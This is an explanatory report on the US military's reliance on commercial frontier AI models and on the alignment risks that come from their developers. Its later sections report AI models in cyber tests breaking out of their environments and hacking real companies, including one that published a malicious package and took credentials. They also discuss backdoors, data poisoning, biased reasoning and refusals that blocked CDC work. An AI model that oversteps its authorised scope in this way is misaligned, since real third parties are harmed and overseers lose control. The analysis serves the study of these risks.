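# Military use of commercial frontier AI models and the alignment risks that come from their developers

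## How the military came to buy general-purpose AI models

The US Department of Defense, also called the Department of War since September 2025, does a growing share of its work with AI models that private companies built for the general market. It has used versions of Google's Gemini, OpenAI's ChatGPT, xAI's Grok and, until it moved to exclude the company in 2026, Anthropic's Claude. These models answer questions, write software, read documents and images, and can carry out tasks by operating other programs. The most capable general-purpose models of their time are known as frontier models.

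For years the department mostly commissioned AI systems for single jobs, such as spotting vehicles in drone video. Since 2025 it has relied increasingly on models that companies train, adjust and replace on their own schedule, largely with other customers in mind. The developer has usually settled much of a model's behaviour before the military first uses it. What the military can find out about a model, and what it can control, depends largely on how developers make these models.

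### How a developer makes a frontier model

Most frontier models are large language models. Such a model is a mathematical function that takes text, cut into short pieces called tokens, and returns a probability for every token that might come next. To write a sentence, a computer picks a likely token, adds it to the text and runs the function again. The function's behaviour depends on its weights, which are billions of initially random numbers that training adjusts.

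The first and largest stage is pretraining. The developer runs an enormous body of text through the model and repeatedly adjusts the weights so that the model gives a higher probability to the token that really came next. If θ is the weights and x_t is the t-th token, the developer is looking for the θ that maximises the sum of log p(x_t | x_1, …, x_{t−1}; θ) over all the text. Facts about ships or Arabic grammar end up in the weights because they help with prediction, without anyone entering them by hand, and working out where the weights store a given fact or habit is a research problem. Pretraining takes months and vast numbers of specialised chips, which is one reason a defence ministry would rather buy a frontier model than make one.

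A pretrained model continues text, so it may well respond to a question with five more questions. To make it useful, the developer trains it further, first by adjusting its weights towards examples of good answers. The developer then has the model produce many answers of its own, scores them and shifts the weights towards those that scored well. The scores can come from human raters, from a second model that imitates human raters, or from an automatic check such as whether a piece of code runs. This later training gives a model its manner and its skill with software tools. It also produces most refusals, the cases in which a model declines to do what a user asks. A trained refusal is a tendency spread through the same weights as everything else, so an administrator cannot delete it like a line in a settings file.

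Alignment is the degree to which a model's behaviour follows the intentions and values it was meant to follow. The word also refers to training a model to behave this way. Developers do most of their alignment work in later training, but they can only score the behaviour they observe and have to hope that it carries over to situations nobody has tested.

Two more layers sit on top of the weights. The first is the system prompt, a set of plain-language instructions that the company running the model places before the user's input. It might assign the model a role, rule out some subjects or describe the tools it can use. Changing it takes minutes and doesn't alter the weights, but the effect can be large. Heidy Khlaaf, chief scientist at the AI Now Institute and a former safety engineer at OpenAI, pointed DefenseScoop to Grok, whose behaviour shifted after a change to its system prompt.

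The other layer is deployment, meaning the servers and software through which people reach the model. Most customers never receive the weights and can only send the model text over a network and read its replies. Anyone who holds the weights can run the model, study its inner workings or retrain it. Government customers often have the same limited access as other customers, but the servers are in a secure environment and the model may be a government variant, such as Anthropic's Claude Gov, which the developer has trained or configured for official users.

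### When the buyer set the task

Project Maven shows how differently military AI used to work. Robert Work, then deputy secretary of defense, set it up in April 2017. Drones were recording far more video than analysts could watch, so the project's first task was to develop software that would find and classify objects in the footage. Drew Cukor, the Marine colonel who ran the project, spoke that year of 38 classes of object. People labeled the objects in video frames, and contractors, including Google for a time, used those labels to train image-recognition networks to do the same on new footage.

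The department decided what this system was for, supplied the video and drew up the list of labels. It could also define success. An evaluator would run the network on labelled frames held back from training, then calculate what fraction of the objects it flagged as trucks were trucks (precision) and what fraction of all the trucks in the frames it flagged (recall). If the results were poor in snow or over cities, the department could order more labelled footage of snow or cities.

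Maven's networks were still opaque. Nobody could interpret their weights directly either, and a good score on held-back frames did not guarantee accuracy on terrain missing from those frames. But they could go wrong in few ways. An image classifier can miss a truck or report one that isn't there, but it can't follow an instruction hidden in a document or refuse on principle to look for trucks.

Almost all of this changes with a general-purpose model. The developer picks the training data, and nobody outside the company may know in detail what is in it. The developer also shapes the model's behavior for all its customers, and the military is a small part of that group. A buyer can't test "staff work" or "intelligence analysis" against a held-back set of frames, because these cover thousands of tasks, many without a single right answer. It can build tests for some of them, but the model it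 is testing is already finished.

Ownership is also harder to settle with general-purpose models. In August 2025 the department issued guidance on intellectual property in AI programmes. *When Deft Hands Are Needed*, published in Business Law Today, describes the aim as securing the rights the department needs to use, maintain, repair and upgrade AI systems throughout their life. It is natural to ask this of a contractor who builds a system to order, but it is a much larger request to a company whose model weights are its main asset and are also used by its other customers.

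### The agreements of 2025

The Pentagon moved cautiously at first. After OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, the Pentagon set up Task Force Lima, which studied generative AI for almost 18 months before endorsing it as an area for investment, according to Breaking Defense's *Anthropic, Google and xAI win $200M each from Pentagon AI chief*. Defense Department offices then got access to several commercial models through an Army workspace. The Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office (CDAO), the department's central AI office, took the larger step in the summer of 2025.

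OpenAI's agreement started first, on June 16, 2025. CDAO (2025) announced the awards to Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI together on July 14, each with a ceiling of $200 million, so later accounts often date all four deals to July. The office called its policy a "commercial-first approach". It wanted the companies' technology and staff to help it develop "agentic" workflows, in which a model drafts a plan and also takes steps to carry it out. These workflows were meant for a variety of mission areas, which the announcement did not list.

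The four firms' contracts were prototype "other transaction" agreements, although one report described them differently. Washington Technology's *Pentagon awards multiple companies $200M contracts for AI tools* (2025) said the firms would compete for task orders under a new contract vehicle. That would suggest an indefinite-quantity contract, under which an agency fixes terms and a ceiling and then places orders as needs arise. But the official announcement in HigherGov's *Other Transaction Agreement HQ08832590014*, an entry in a commercial database of federal contracts, describes Anthropic's award as a fixed-amount prototype "other transaction" agreement. HigherGov's *Other Transaction Agreement HQ08832590012* has the same wording for OpenAI, as does EnvZone's *Google Public Sector Lands $200M DOD Contract to Develop Frontier AI* (2025) for Google. A fourth agreement of this type, in HigherGov's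 *Other Transaction Agreement HQ08832590015*, went to a San Francisco company called AIQ Phase LLC. The agreement's number is the next in the series and CDAO announced only four awards, so AIQ Phase is almost certainly the entity through which xAI signed. Anthropic itself described a two-year prototype agreement, and the contract papers released since then also concern prototypes.

Congress lets the department sign agreements known as other transactions outside most of the ordinary procurement rules, partly to attract companies that are deterred by those rules. The two sides negotiate many terms that a standard contract would fix in advance. If a competitively awarded prototype succeeds, the department can usually move to production with the same company without a new competition. A small experimental agreement can therefore lead to a much larger one, on terms that began as a negotiation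 between one office and one developer.

These agreements were small at the start. Each announcement gave a value of $200 million, but the department obligated $1,999,998 per award, one percent of the ceiling. Firm commitments to the four companies totaled about $8 million, compared with the $800 million Breaking Defense calculated if the office exercised every option. OpenAI's public record, last modified at the end of March 2026, still showed a total of about $2 million, though it would not include payments under other contracts or classified ones. The 2025 announcements estimated completion in July 2026, but the records run two years, to July 2027 for Anthropic and June 2027 for OpenAI. A later extension added OpenAI's second year.

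Even the full $200 million ceiling would have given the Defense Department limited commercial leverage over OpenAI. Spread over two years, it came to about one percent a year of the $10 billion in annualised revenue that OpenAI had just reported. The department, with a budget of roughly a trillion dollars, is used to suppliers that depend on its business, but on revenue alone OpenAI could have afforded to lose it. The department had other sources of influence, such as prestige, access to problems found nowhere else and the legal power to shut a supplier out.

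The award announcements all describe the work as prototypes for "critical national security challenges" in both warfighting and enterprise domains, where "enterprise" means the office work that any large organisation does. OpenAI presented its own agreement almost entirely in terms of office work and did not mention warfighting. It listed easier access to health care for service members and their families, better use of acquisition data, and support for cyber defence, all within its usage policies, which are its contractual rules on what customers may do with its models. DefenseScoop asked CDAO whether and how it had vetted the four models before signing, and reported that the office was not fully transparent about it.

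### What the released documents show

Much of what the public knows about the agreed work comes from a lawsuit that the news site The Intercept brought under the Freedom of Information Act, with help from Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology. The Intercept obtained more than 400 pages of contract papers, many heavily redacted, which cover the original 2025 agreements with all four companies and several later amendments.

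The agreements resemble a joint project more than a software purchase. According to The Intercept's *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal*, the companies agreed to build prototypes that would improve military advantage, usefulness or decision-making, with applications from logistics and intelligence to warfighting. All four agreements provide for sharing information in both directions. The department may give the companies test datasets for its own uses, briefings on missions and threats, and its plans for adopting AI. The companies give feedback on the department's AI strategy and brief it on how their models perform and where the technology is heading. They also promised to forecast the risks their next models might bring.

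Google was to give the Pentagon classified and unclassified briefings on how adversaries use AI, and to lead seminars on responsible AI. Engineers and policy experts from all four firms were to take part in tabletop exercises, in which participants talk through a simulated crisis. One stated purpose of this contact was "iterative refinement of frontier AI models" for fields such as intelligence analysis, cybersecurity and autonomous systems.

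The 2025 agreements give the Defense Department some influence over developers, because it can explain what it needs, hand over test data and expect models to change in response. This partly answers the worry that the military simply takes whatever the market offers, but the companies still do the refining. In Maven's early years, the department brought a defined problem and a contractor solved it. Under the 2025 agreements, the companies also help the department decide what its problems are and what AI could do about them, so it depends on its suppliers for part of the expertise it would need to judge those suppliers.

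Sophia Goodfriend, a research fellow at Cambridge who studies military uses of machine learning, told The Intercept that engineers were working "in lockstep" with the department on systems for surveillance, targeting and killing. Her claim goes further than the passages The Intercept quotes, which mention warfighting and autonomous systems in general terms and otherwise mostly describe briefings, exercises and prototypes. She may still be right, because evidence for her claim would most likely appear in the descriptions of deliverables the government added later, which it blacked out, citing military secrecy and corporate confidentiality. Her more modest point, that the companies are much more involved in military AI development than outsiders had understood, is hard to dispute on this evidence.

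On February 27, 2026, OpenAI signed a contract amendment covering the military's classified networks. Under it, the company embeds engineers with the armed forces to help government staff set up and use the system, and can send them to combatant commands, the headquarters that direct operations in the field. The amendment has a section headed "System Oversight", but the government redacted all of its text. The Intercept found no such section in the papers it had received on Google and xAI, but it was still waiting for those companies' classified-network contracts, which might contain one. One released OpenAI document has a clause on models with "minimal refusal rates", but it may be only a draft. *The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No* reports that both OpenAI and the department said it was.

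### From prototype to daily use

Claude was in wide use inside the department before the contract disputes of 2026. It had come in partly through Palantir, a data analytics company approved for classified work, because Anthropic had agreed to integrate its models with Palantir's software. The New York Times explainer *A Guide to the Pentagon’s Dance With Anthropic and OpenAI* (2026) gives this integration as the reason Claude spread so widely, and adds that the department separately used Anthropic's technology to analyse imagery and other intelligence data. When Anthropic and the Pentagon fell out in early 2026 over a direct agreement for classified networks, Claude was already running on some of those networks through Palantir's software.

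The department built its own portal for unclassified work, GenAI.mil, and launched it on December 9, 2025, for more than three million service members, civilian employees and contractors. Google's Gemini for Government was the only model at launch. Some staff first learned of the portal from a pop-up on their screens reading "I want YOU to use AI" (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *Pentagon gives 3 million workers access to special ChatGPT and Grok versions*). Officials promised to add Claude, ChatGPT and Grok. Claude was never added, because Anthropic wanted contractual limits on mass surveillance of Americans and on lethal autonomous weapons, and the department insisted on using the models it bought for any lawful purpose.

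In late February 2026 the department reached its classified-network agreement with OpenAI. Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Defends Pentagon Deal, Claims Safety Exceeds Anthropic’s* reported that it had also reached one with xAI for Grok. On May 1 the department expanded the group to eight companies: SpaceX (which by then included xAI), OpenAI, Google, Nvidia, Reflection, Microsoft, Amazon Web Services and Oracle. Their technology was to run at Impact Levels 6 and 7, the department's grades for classified computing environments. Several of these firms mainly sell chips or cloud computing, so not all eight were competing suppliers of frontier models. Reflection, an AI start-up, had not yet publicly released a model.

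The department disclosed little about the agreements beyond the fact that they allow "lawful operational use". In a letter to Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth that July, Senator Elizabeth Warren (2026) asked for the full contract language, whether all eight companies had the same terms and what testing the department does to compare models for a given use. She also objected to the department's main evidence of success, which was that the system had drawn 1.3 million users, tens of millions of prompts and hundreds of thousands of AI agents in five months. Her objection is fair, because these figures show that people use the system but don't measure how often its answers are right.

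By then the US military had used these models in war. In March the Wall Street Journal reported that US Central Command had used Claude in the bombing of Iran, including to identify targets, even though Hegseth had already banned it. Court filings in June disclosed that a government version of Grok had run during the same campaign inside the Maven Smart System, the targeting and intelligence platform that grew out of Project Maven. The programme had begun by training its own networks to find trucks, and now it also used the model underlying a commercial chatbot. Cameron Stanley, the department's chief digital and AI officer, said the system had contributed to the use of more than 2,000 munitions against 2,000 targets within 96 hours, but it is unclear how much of that depended on Grok rather than the rest of the platform.

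The military cannot examine how the models it buys were trained, and developers may be unable to find out how it uses them. Bloomberg News asked Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, whether the company's tools had played a part in an American airstrike that killed 120 Iranian schoolchildren on the first day of the war. He did not know, according to The Intercept.

On August 31, 2026, ChatGPT and Grok joined Gemini on GenAI.mil. All three had clearance for Impact Level 5, which covers sensitive but unclassified information (Vincent, 2026, *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon's enterprise genAI portal*). Officials and people familiar with the work described routine uses in planning and policy documents, travel forms, market research and supply chains. OpenAI's version, ChatGPT Mil, keeps its data inside the department's environment, and Quiroz-Gutierrez noted that OpenAI does not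 train its models on that data. The portal had 1.7 million users at that point. Less than a month later, the department's top AI officer reported a new high of more than 2 million users in one week (Graham, 2026, *GenAI.mil saw more than 2 million users in one week*).

Meanwhile, the military was dropping Anthropic as a supplier. *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (Vincent, 2026) described a fast-tracked migration to other suppliers. The officials who outlined the migration also gave details of the first department-wide deployments of frontier models tuned for military use. On September 25, a federal appeals court upheld the company's exclusion from military contracts, a month after a district judge had ruled against the government (*US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic*, Defense News, 2026).

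## What vendor-side alignment risk is and what it is not

When the Defense Department moved to exclude Anthropic in March 2026, Emil Michael, its under secretary for research and engineering, set out the risks in a four-page memo. The main passages appear in the US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). Michael warned that Anthropic could disable Claude or alter its behaviour in the middle of an operation, that the model could degrade as the company introduced new data, and that it could contain "hidden biases or backdoors". He also held Anthropic's terms of service and its dealings with the press against it. Some of these worries concern a model's weights and others concern a contract or the character of the people who run the company, so a fix for one kind would do little for the others.

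Vendor-side alignment risk is the risk that a purchased model behaves against its buyer's legitimate intentions because of something that happened in its development. Development here includes pretraining, later training and any standing instructions the developer supplies with it. This definition is narrower than Michael's list. An analyst who writes a careless prompt creates a different kind of risk.

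The word "legitimate" excludes cases where a model refuses an unlawful order, because the buyer loses nothing it was entitled to. Officials and developers can still disagree about what is legitimate, especially where the law is older than the technology. Anthropic argues that this is true of the law on AI surveillance of Americans.

### Six problems that debate runs together

| Problem | Who could know of it | Who could correct it | Does intent matter? |
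|---|---|---|---|
| Behaviour the developer intended and the buyer dislikes | The developer, and the buyer once it runs into the behaviour | The developer, by retraining or supplying a variant; sometimes the buyer, with a new system prompt | Yes. The two sides can argue over a deliberate choice |
| Misalignment nobody intended | Perhaps nobody until it causes trouble; the developer has the best chance | The developer, through further training, with no guarantee | No. Nobody chose it |
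| Tampering by the developer or an insider | Whoever did it, which may not include the company's management | An honest developer that finds it; otherwise the buyer has to change supplier | Yes. Without intent it isn't tampering |
| Poisoning by an outsider | The attacker, and anyone who manages to detect it | The developer, by removing the bad data and retraining | The attacker's does; the developer may be blameless |
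| A usage policy | Both sides, who can read it | Both sides, by renegotiating | Yes. The contract records what they agreed |
| Ordinary error | Anyone able to check the answer | The developer can make it rarer; the buyer can check outputs | No |

The usage policy is the easiest of these to separate from the model. Anthropic's policy for defence work allowed offensive cyber operations, analysis of foreign intelligence and some intelligence collection. It retained the limits on mass surveillance of Americans and on lethal autonomous weapons that had kept Claude off GenAI.mil. The US District Court for the Northern District of California described the policy as "a purely contractual limit", because Anthropic has no technical means of enforcing it and cannot directly see what the military does with Claude. If an officer asked for something the contract prohibits, the model would comply or refuse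 according to its training, not the contract.

Michael's memo nevertheless lists the terms of service among the things that raised the risk. Including them makes sense only if they are evidence of what the company might do. A company that insists on limits in a contract might later secretly train the same limits into a model, which would be tampering.

James Harlow, the Justice Department lawyer who defended the exclusion, made roughly this argument at a hearing that Parloff live-blogged in *Anthropic v. U.S. Department of War* (2026). Harlow said that the department could take a rifle apart to check it but could not inspect a frontier model that way, and that each new version could introduce an undisclosed guardrail. Anthropic's lawyer, Michael Mongan, answered that every frontier developer's models are opaque, and that a real saboteur would promise anything and then carry out the sabotage,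 rather than take a public stand over two contract terms.

Mongan's answer is persuasive about motive, but it doesn't resolve the technical worry. If the department can't find a hidden guardrail in a model, that is true whether or not it trusts the company that made it. The government conceded that Claude itself is no riskier than any other "black box" model.

Outsiders might do similar damage without the developer's knowledge. Much pretraining text comes from the open web, and an attacker who plants documents there might be able to give a model a backdoor, meaning hidden behaviour that appears only under particular conditions. Khlaaf raised this possibility with DefenseScoop, as did Jack Shanahan, a retired Air Force lieutenant general and the first head of the Pentagon's Joint Artificial Intelligence Center. Shanahan asked what would happen if China had gained access to the data behind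 a model that was helping to write an intelligence assessment. Neither pointed to a known case in a model the Pentagon had bought.

Ordinary error is harder to distinguish from misalignment, because training produces both. A model may invent a citation or misread a map because it isn't good enough at the task. One rough test is whether a more capable model, trained towards the same ends, would stop doing it. Greater ability should make invented citations rarer, but it doesn't reliably fix misalignment, and it lets a misaligned model do more damage.

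### The refusals at the CDC

In 2025 Claude refused some prompts from the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), which was using the general commercial model rather than Claude Gov. The CDC has good reasons to ask questions about pathogens that a developer would not welcome from an anonymous customer, which probably explains the refusals. Anthropic worked with the government and outside partners to make the model usable for the agency's work. The court found nothing in the record to suggest that the CDC thought the limits were malicious or even negligent, or that it was unhappy with how Anthropic resolved the matter.

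Harlow told the court that a guardrail had stopped the CDC from putting Claude to a permitted use. He said this was exactly what the department feared, because the same thing in a military setting could endanger troops and civilians. Judge Rita Lin objected that the CDC had been using a commercial model, which came with restrictions. Both points are sound, as Parloff reports them. The product blocked a legitimate buyer from using it for a legitimate purpose, so this was a small example of vendor-side alignment risk. Anthropic presumably wanted the restriction to apply to the general public but not to the CDC.

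But the case is poor evidence of tampering, because users can see refusals and complain about them, and here the developer responded. The refusals may not even have come from the weights, since commercial Claude runs with separate safeguards that can intervene when they detect harmful activity. Claude Gov has only a limited monitor, which cannot block anything and records risk scores that Anthropic cannot see. For a military user, a refusal like those in the CDC case would be worrying if it first appeared in combat because nobody had tried that kind of request before.

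### Grok's new instructions

In July 2025, the month CDAO announced its award to xAI, Grok praised Adolf Hitler, called itself MechaHitler and produced other antisemitic content. Khlaaf told DefenseScoop that Grok's team had updated the system prompt to nudge the model towards a particular view. If so, the episode combined a deliberate choice by the developer with misalignment that xAI almost certainly did not intend.

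The failure was also highly visible, and xAI could undo the change quickly. Khlaaf argued more broadly that AI companies and even adversaries can always nudge a model, and that this gives them far too much control over military systems. The episode is good evidence that a developer can shift a model's behaviour with little effort and by more than it intended. How much control this gives xAI over a military system depends on who writes the system prompt there. If the department or one of its contractors writes it, xAI can't repeat this particular change, though the department could make the same mistake itself.

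### Models that entered outside systems

Developers disclosed much better documented cases of unintended misalignment in the summer of 2026. On July 21, OpenAI revealed that several of its models had broken out of an isolated test environment through a previously unknown software flaw. They then got into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models and datasets. Fortune (2026) reports that the models were trying to cheat on a cybersecurity benchmark.

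Anthropic responded by searching 141,006 of its own test runs and described three break-ins in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026). It found a fourth in August. A later scan of about 481 million transcripts turned up nothing else as serious.

All four happened during capture-the-flag exercises built by Irregular, an outside testing firm. In these exercises, a model has to break into a target machine and retrieve a hidden piece of information. According to the prompts, the models had no internet access, but a configuration error had left the connection open. The prompts also set no limits on where to look. The models had their safety training, but Anthropic ran them without their usual safeguards against hacking, as is standard when measuring what a model can do.

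Claude Mythos 5 went furthest. In its fictional scenario, it found instructions telling employees to install a Python package that did not exist. It set out to publish a malicious package under that name on PyPI, the real repository from which most Python software comes. It needed an account, which required an email address, which required a phone number. The model tried payment credentials and looked for cryptocurrency to buy a number. When that failed, it found a free email service and published the package. Over about an hour, 15 real systems downloaded and ran it. One belonged to a security company, and the model used credentials from that machine to get into the company's database.

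Early in the run, Mythos 5 wrote that doing this on the real internet would be "NOT okay". It then concluded that it was in a simulation, partly because the systems showed a date in 2026.

In four runs, Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company that shared a name with its fictional target, and each time it continued after recognising that the company was real. An internal research model scanned roughly 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application, then stopped when it realised that the system was unrelated to the exercise. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 tried eight times to abandon its task after losing access to its target, and broke into other organisations' systems along the way.

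In July Anthropic judged the first three cases "closer to a harness and operational failure" than to a failure of alignment. On this view, the models had attacked real systems because they thought the systems were part of the exercise. Anthropic had changed its mind by September, after its researchers reran the models from chosen points in the transcripts and edited the evidence the models saw. When the researchers made it clearer that the internet was real, Mythos 5 acknowledged possible harm more often but generally went ahead anyway. It stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Other copies of Mythos 5, shown the same outputs without the preceding context, were much more likely to see them as signs of a real system. The research model usually continued when the researchers replayed the moment at which it had stopped, so its original decision to stop looked like chance.

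Anthropic now describes two forms of misalignment: biased reasoning, in which a model interprets evidence in whatever way lets it continue, and recklessness, a willingness to do harm in pursuit of a narrow task. The company also regretted having made strong claims about the models' beliefs based on the models' own statements. It qualified the charge of misalignment by noting that each model was working alone on its assigned task and that none tried to hide what it had done.

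The configuration error was a human mistake, but it explains only how the models got onto the internet. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) reports that in a separate test, the UK AI Security Institute deliberately gave Mythos 5 internet access and the model still took unauthorised actions online.

These cases also show how long unintended misalignment can go unnoticed. The fourth break-in happened in January, seven months before Anthropic found it. The first two victims the company reached had not detected anything. Its pre-release audits had found no signs of misalignment this severe, and it could not find a single root cause in training.

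The problem has been only partly corrected. Anthropic built a simulated version of the exercise and counted the runs in which a model did something severely harmful, such as planting a malicious package or breaking into a third party's system. Mythos 5 did so in 82 percent of runs, compared with 31 percent for Claude Opus 5 and 33 percent for Claude Mythos 5.1, which are both newer. The older Opus 4.7 did so in 22 percent, so the rate has not fallen steadily as models have become more capable. The absolute figures are probably too high, because an automated auditor was trying to provoke bad behaviour. In some runs, the models also correctly wrote that they were in a simulation.

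Other developers had similar trouble with the same testing firm, Irregular. *An AI model from Meta also hacked another company during testing* (Willison, 2026) quotes a Meta spokesperson who blamed a misconfiguration by Irregular for letting Meta's Muse Spark model online. Meta promised a full retrospective. *Gemini hacked multiple companies in cybersecurity test gone awry* (Kerns, 2026) reports that Google confirmed in September that Gemini models had broken into three companies' servers in May, also during an Irregular test and reportedly without retrieving any information. Gemini used basic methods, guessing passwords in one case and finding publicly available credentials in the others, according to *Gemini Autonomously Hacked Three Real Companies During Google's Cybersecurity Test* (Free Press Journal, 2026).

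Reuters' *Meta AI model hacks another company during testing* (2026) distinguishes the configuration errors at Meta and Anthropic from the OpenAI case, in which the AI agent found its own way onto the internet. Kerns likewise attributes the Google case to human error. Human error may be the full explanation, but Anthropic thought much the same about its own models until it investigated further. An outsider would need similar reruns and transcripts from Meta and Google to tell whether their models made an honest mistake about their surroundings or reasoned in a biased way. OpenAI and Google both supply models on GenAI.mil, so dropping Anthropic does not remove this problem for the department.

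### Does the misalignment carry over into military use?

It is tempting to go straight from these failures to the danger of using commercial models in war. Khlaaf had already argued in 2025 that commercial models pose a much greater safety and security threat than models built for the military. For misalignment in particular, the argument needs five steps:

1. Commercial frontier models sometimes act against people's intentions in ways that nobody designed.
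2. Developers' tests before release do not reliably catch this.
3. The military's version inherits the tendency from the commercial model.
4. Military tasks, tools and settings still bring the tendency out.
5. Nobody stops the resulting action before it does harm.

Anthropic's own assessment is enough to establish the first two. The last depends on the people using the system. The argument is weakest in the middle, at inheritance and the change of setting. A government variant may have had different later training, and it runs with its own tools, instructions and safeguards. Small differences seem to matter a great deal. In the simulated hacking exercise, the rate of severely harmful action across eight Claude models ranged from 12 percent for Claude Sonnet 5 to 82 percent for Mythos 5. If one company's commercial models differ this much, a government variant's rate could be higher or far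 lower than that of the most similar commercial model, and nobody can infer one from the other.

The change of setting doesn't clearly favour the military, though. Anthropic gives ordinary customers two reassurances, and both are weaker for the armed forces. First, it thinks the behaviour is unlikely when nobody has told Claude to carry out a cyberattack, but its policy for defence work permitted offensive cyber operations. Second, it points to the safeguards on its production models. Its cyber classifiers, which screen for hacking, would have blocked all three of the incidents it studied in depth. But they would have reacted almost immediately, probably because the instructions described an attack. A military hacking unit would also give instructions that describe attacks, so it could hardly leave the classifiers on. Claude Gov also has a monitor, but it cannot intervene.

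The behaviour also appeared outside hacking, when Anthropic simulated software and data engineering tasks that a model could finish only by probing or breaking out of its test environment. Mythos 5 tried to cross the boundary in 59 percent of runs and Mythos 5.1 in none. Impossible tasks and unclear authorisation seem to trigger this behaviour, and Anthropic does not know how often they arise in real use. They don't seem rare in military work. The commercial failures give the department a strong reason to test its own versions in its own settings, but they provide very little indication of what failure rate to expect.

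### Are trained-in values themselves the hazard?

Michael has a more basic objection, which applies even if nothing goes wrong. He told CNBC that Claude models would "pollute" the supply chain because they have a "different policy preference" built into them. The Decoder's *US War Department CTO says Anthropic's AI models "pollute" the supply chain* reports that he pointed to Anthropic's constitution and said soldiers could end up with ineffective weapons and body armour as a result.

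*Claude's constitution* sets out, in about 22,000 words by Lawfare's count, how Anthropic wants Claude to behave. The company uses the document to shape the model and also publishes it as a statement to the public. Its stated aim is a model that is exceptionally helpful while also being honest, thoughtful and caring about the world.

Michael's complaint rests on a serious argument. Elected officials, Congress and the courts decide what the US military may do, and nobody elected Anthropic. The department can see a contract term and negotiate over it or turn down the contract, but it can't strike out a moral judgement in a model's weights, which could affect any answer. Harlow warned the court of a "corporate moral judgment" that might enter a future version of Claude. Michael was still making the same demand in September, when he said the department needed to use software "for all lawful purposes,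 in an unconstrained way", according to Claims Journal's *Top Pentagon Official Rejects Anthropic Researcher's AI Warning* (2026).

Nobody can supply a model trained with no values. Someone has to decide which answers later training rewards, and a developer that skipped this stage would be left with a text predictor that reproduces the attitudes in its training data. Even "follow every lawful order" is a value, and a model trained on it would need to tell lawful orders from unlawful ones and deal with orders that are vague or contradict each other. Anthropic's constitution attributes most foreseeable cases of unsafe AI to causes that include harmful values, some of them subtle, which is an argument for choosing a model's values deliberately.

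Michael could accept all of this and still object to Anthropic's choices. Developers can train for a narrower set of values or for fewer refusals, which the department has shown an interest in. The dispute is then over who chooses the values and whether the buyer can know what they are, and a military buyer has good reason to care about both.

The claim about body armour needs more support than he gave it, because it would require Claude's ethics to make its work worse, and the known cases do not resemble that. At the CDC, users could see that the model had refused. In the hacking exercises, the models had too little restraint and kept going when they should have stopped. Anthropic found that more alignment training reduced biased reasoning on a separate test, so a department that asked for this training to be removed might get more of the behaviour it has most reason to fear.

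However, neither side can infer the values of Claude Gov, the military's version, from the published constitution. The US District Court for the Northern District of California listed alignment training as one of three layers of protection on commercial Claude, and said that some of these also exist on Claude Gov. That leaves open how closely the values Anthropic trained into Claude Gov match the ones it has published.

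## Who can change a model once the military runs it

Anthropic cannot adjust the values it trained into Claude Gov in a copy that the military is already running. The government at first argued otherwise. On March 17, 2026, two weeks after his memo, Michael told the US District Court for the Northern District of California in a declaration that Anthropic's leaders were reasonably likely to alter Claude or shut it off before or during a military operation. A week later he filed another declaration, which discussed only the risk from model updates. The government's lawyers then wrote that real-time access was not the department's "true concern". The court treated this change in the government's argument as a sign of pretext.

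Whether or not it is a pretext, the worry about updates makes more technical sense than the worry about a remote off switch, at least for Claude Gov. The steps between the company that trains the model and the person who types in a request show why.

### How Claude Gov reaches its users

Anthropic trains the model and provides it to the department or a prime contractor, then has no further part in the deployment. A cloud company supplies the servers inside a secure government environment. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) describes Claude as deeply integrated into the Maven Smart System, which Palantir helped build and which runs on Amazon's cloud. An analyst's request can therefore pass through both companies' systems before it reaches Claude. Anthropic never sees the request, and it can't see the risk scores that Claude Gov's monitor records.

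The district court accepted that the running copy is static, meaning that it does not degrade or change on its own, and that Anthropic cannot access it, alter it or shut it down. A model samples its reply from p(reply | context; θ), where θ is the weights and the context is everything the model reads, including the system prompt, the user's request, any documents and tool results. In a static copy θ never changes, even if a user pastes a thousand intelligence reports into the context. The gradual degradation that Michael warned of could therefore appear only in a newly trained model.

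The context does change, and behaviour changes with it. If a contractor rewrites the system prompt or the department connects Claude to a new database, the same weights may give different answers. The department and its contractors, not the developer, control these changes.

Fixed weights also don't guarantee that a model will behave next year as it did in testing. A backdoor already in the weights at delivery could respond to a date or place name that no tester used. Nobody has shown that Claude contains one, and the court found nothing in the government's record to explain how one would work. Anthropic's lack of access rules out interference after delivery, but not a backdoor that the company or an intruder built in beforehand.

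Much of this account comes from a declaration by Thiyagu Ramasamy, Anthropic's head of public sector. A company's account of its own product normally calls for caution, but the department did not rebut Ramasamy and had put nothing about the technology into its own record, and its lawyers relied on his description of how it tests models. Ramasamy also stated that Anthropic could provide an update only with the approval of the government and its cloud provider, which AI News' *Anthropic denies it could sabotage AI tools during war* (2026) identifies as Amazon Web Services.

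The government contested the point more strongly in the appeals court, whose judges had asked both sides how Anthropic could affect its models before or after delivery. Anthropic's *Brief of Petitioner* (2026) responds to a newer declaration in which Michael listed ways the company could supposedly still affect them after delivery. One of these apparently involved Anthropic engineers with security clearances. Anthropic answered that only the department could give those engineers access and that they would work under the department's oversight. That answer is reasonable, but it means the barrier depends partly on how the department supervises them. Anthropic also limits its claim to "existing arrangements".

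In March, the blogger thezvi described Claude Gov differently in *A Tale of Three Contracts*, relying partly on private sources. In that account, Anthropic's classifiers could refuse requests and its engineers could monitor queries. The court's version is more reliable because it rests on a declaration that the government had strong reason to contest but did not contest in the district court.

### OpenAI kept more of the controls

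A developer can instead keep its access. OpenAI's *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026), posted on February 28 and updated on March 2, describes an arrangement for classified networks that differs on almost every point. The models run only in the cloud, not on "edge" devices such as computers aboard a drone. OpenAI runs a "safety stack" of classifiers and other software that check how people use the models, and it keeps full discretion over what the stack includes. OpenAI engineers with security clearances help the government, and cleared safety and alignment researchers are "in the loop".

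| | Claude Gov, from the court order and filings | OpenAI's classified deployment, by its own account |
|---|---|---|
| Who trains the model? | Anthropic | OpenAI |
| Who runs it? | The department or its contractors, on a cloud provider's servers | A cloud deployment, with safety software that OpenAI runs |
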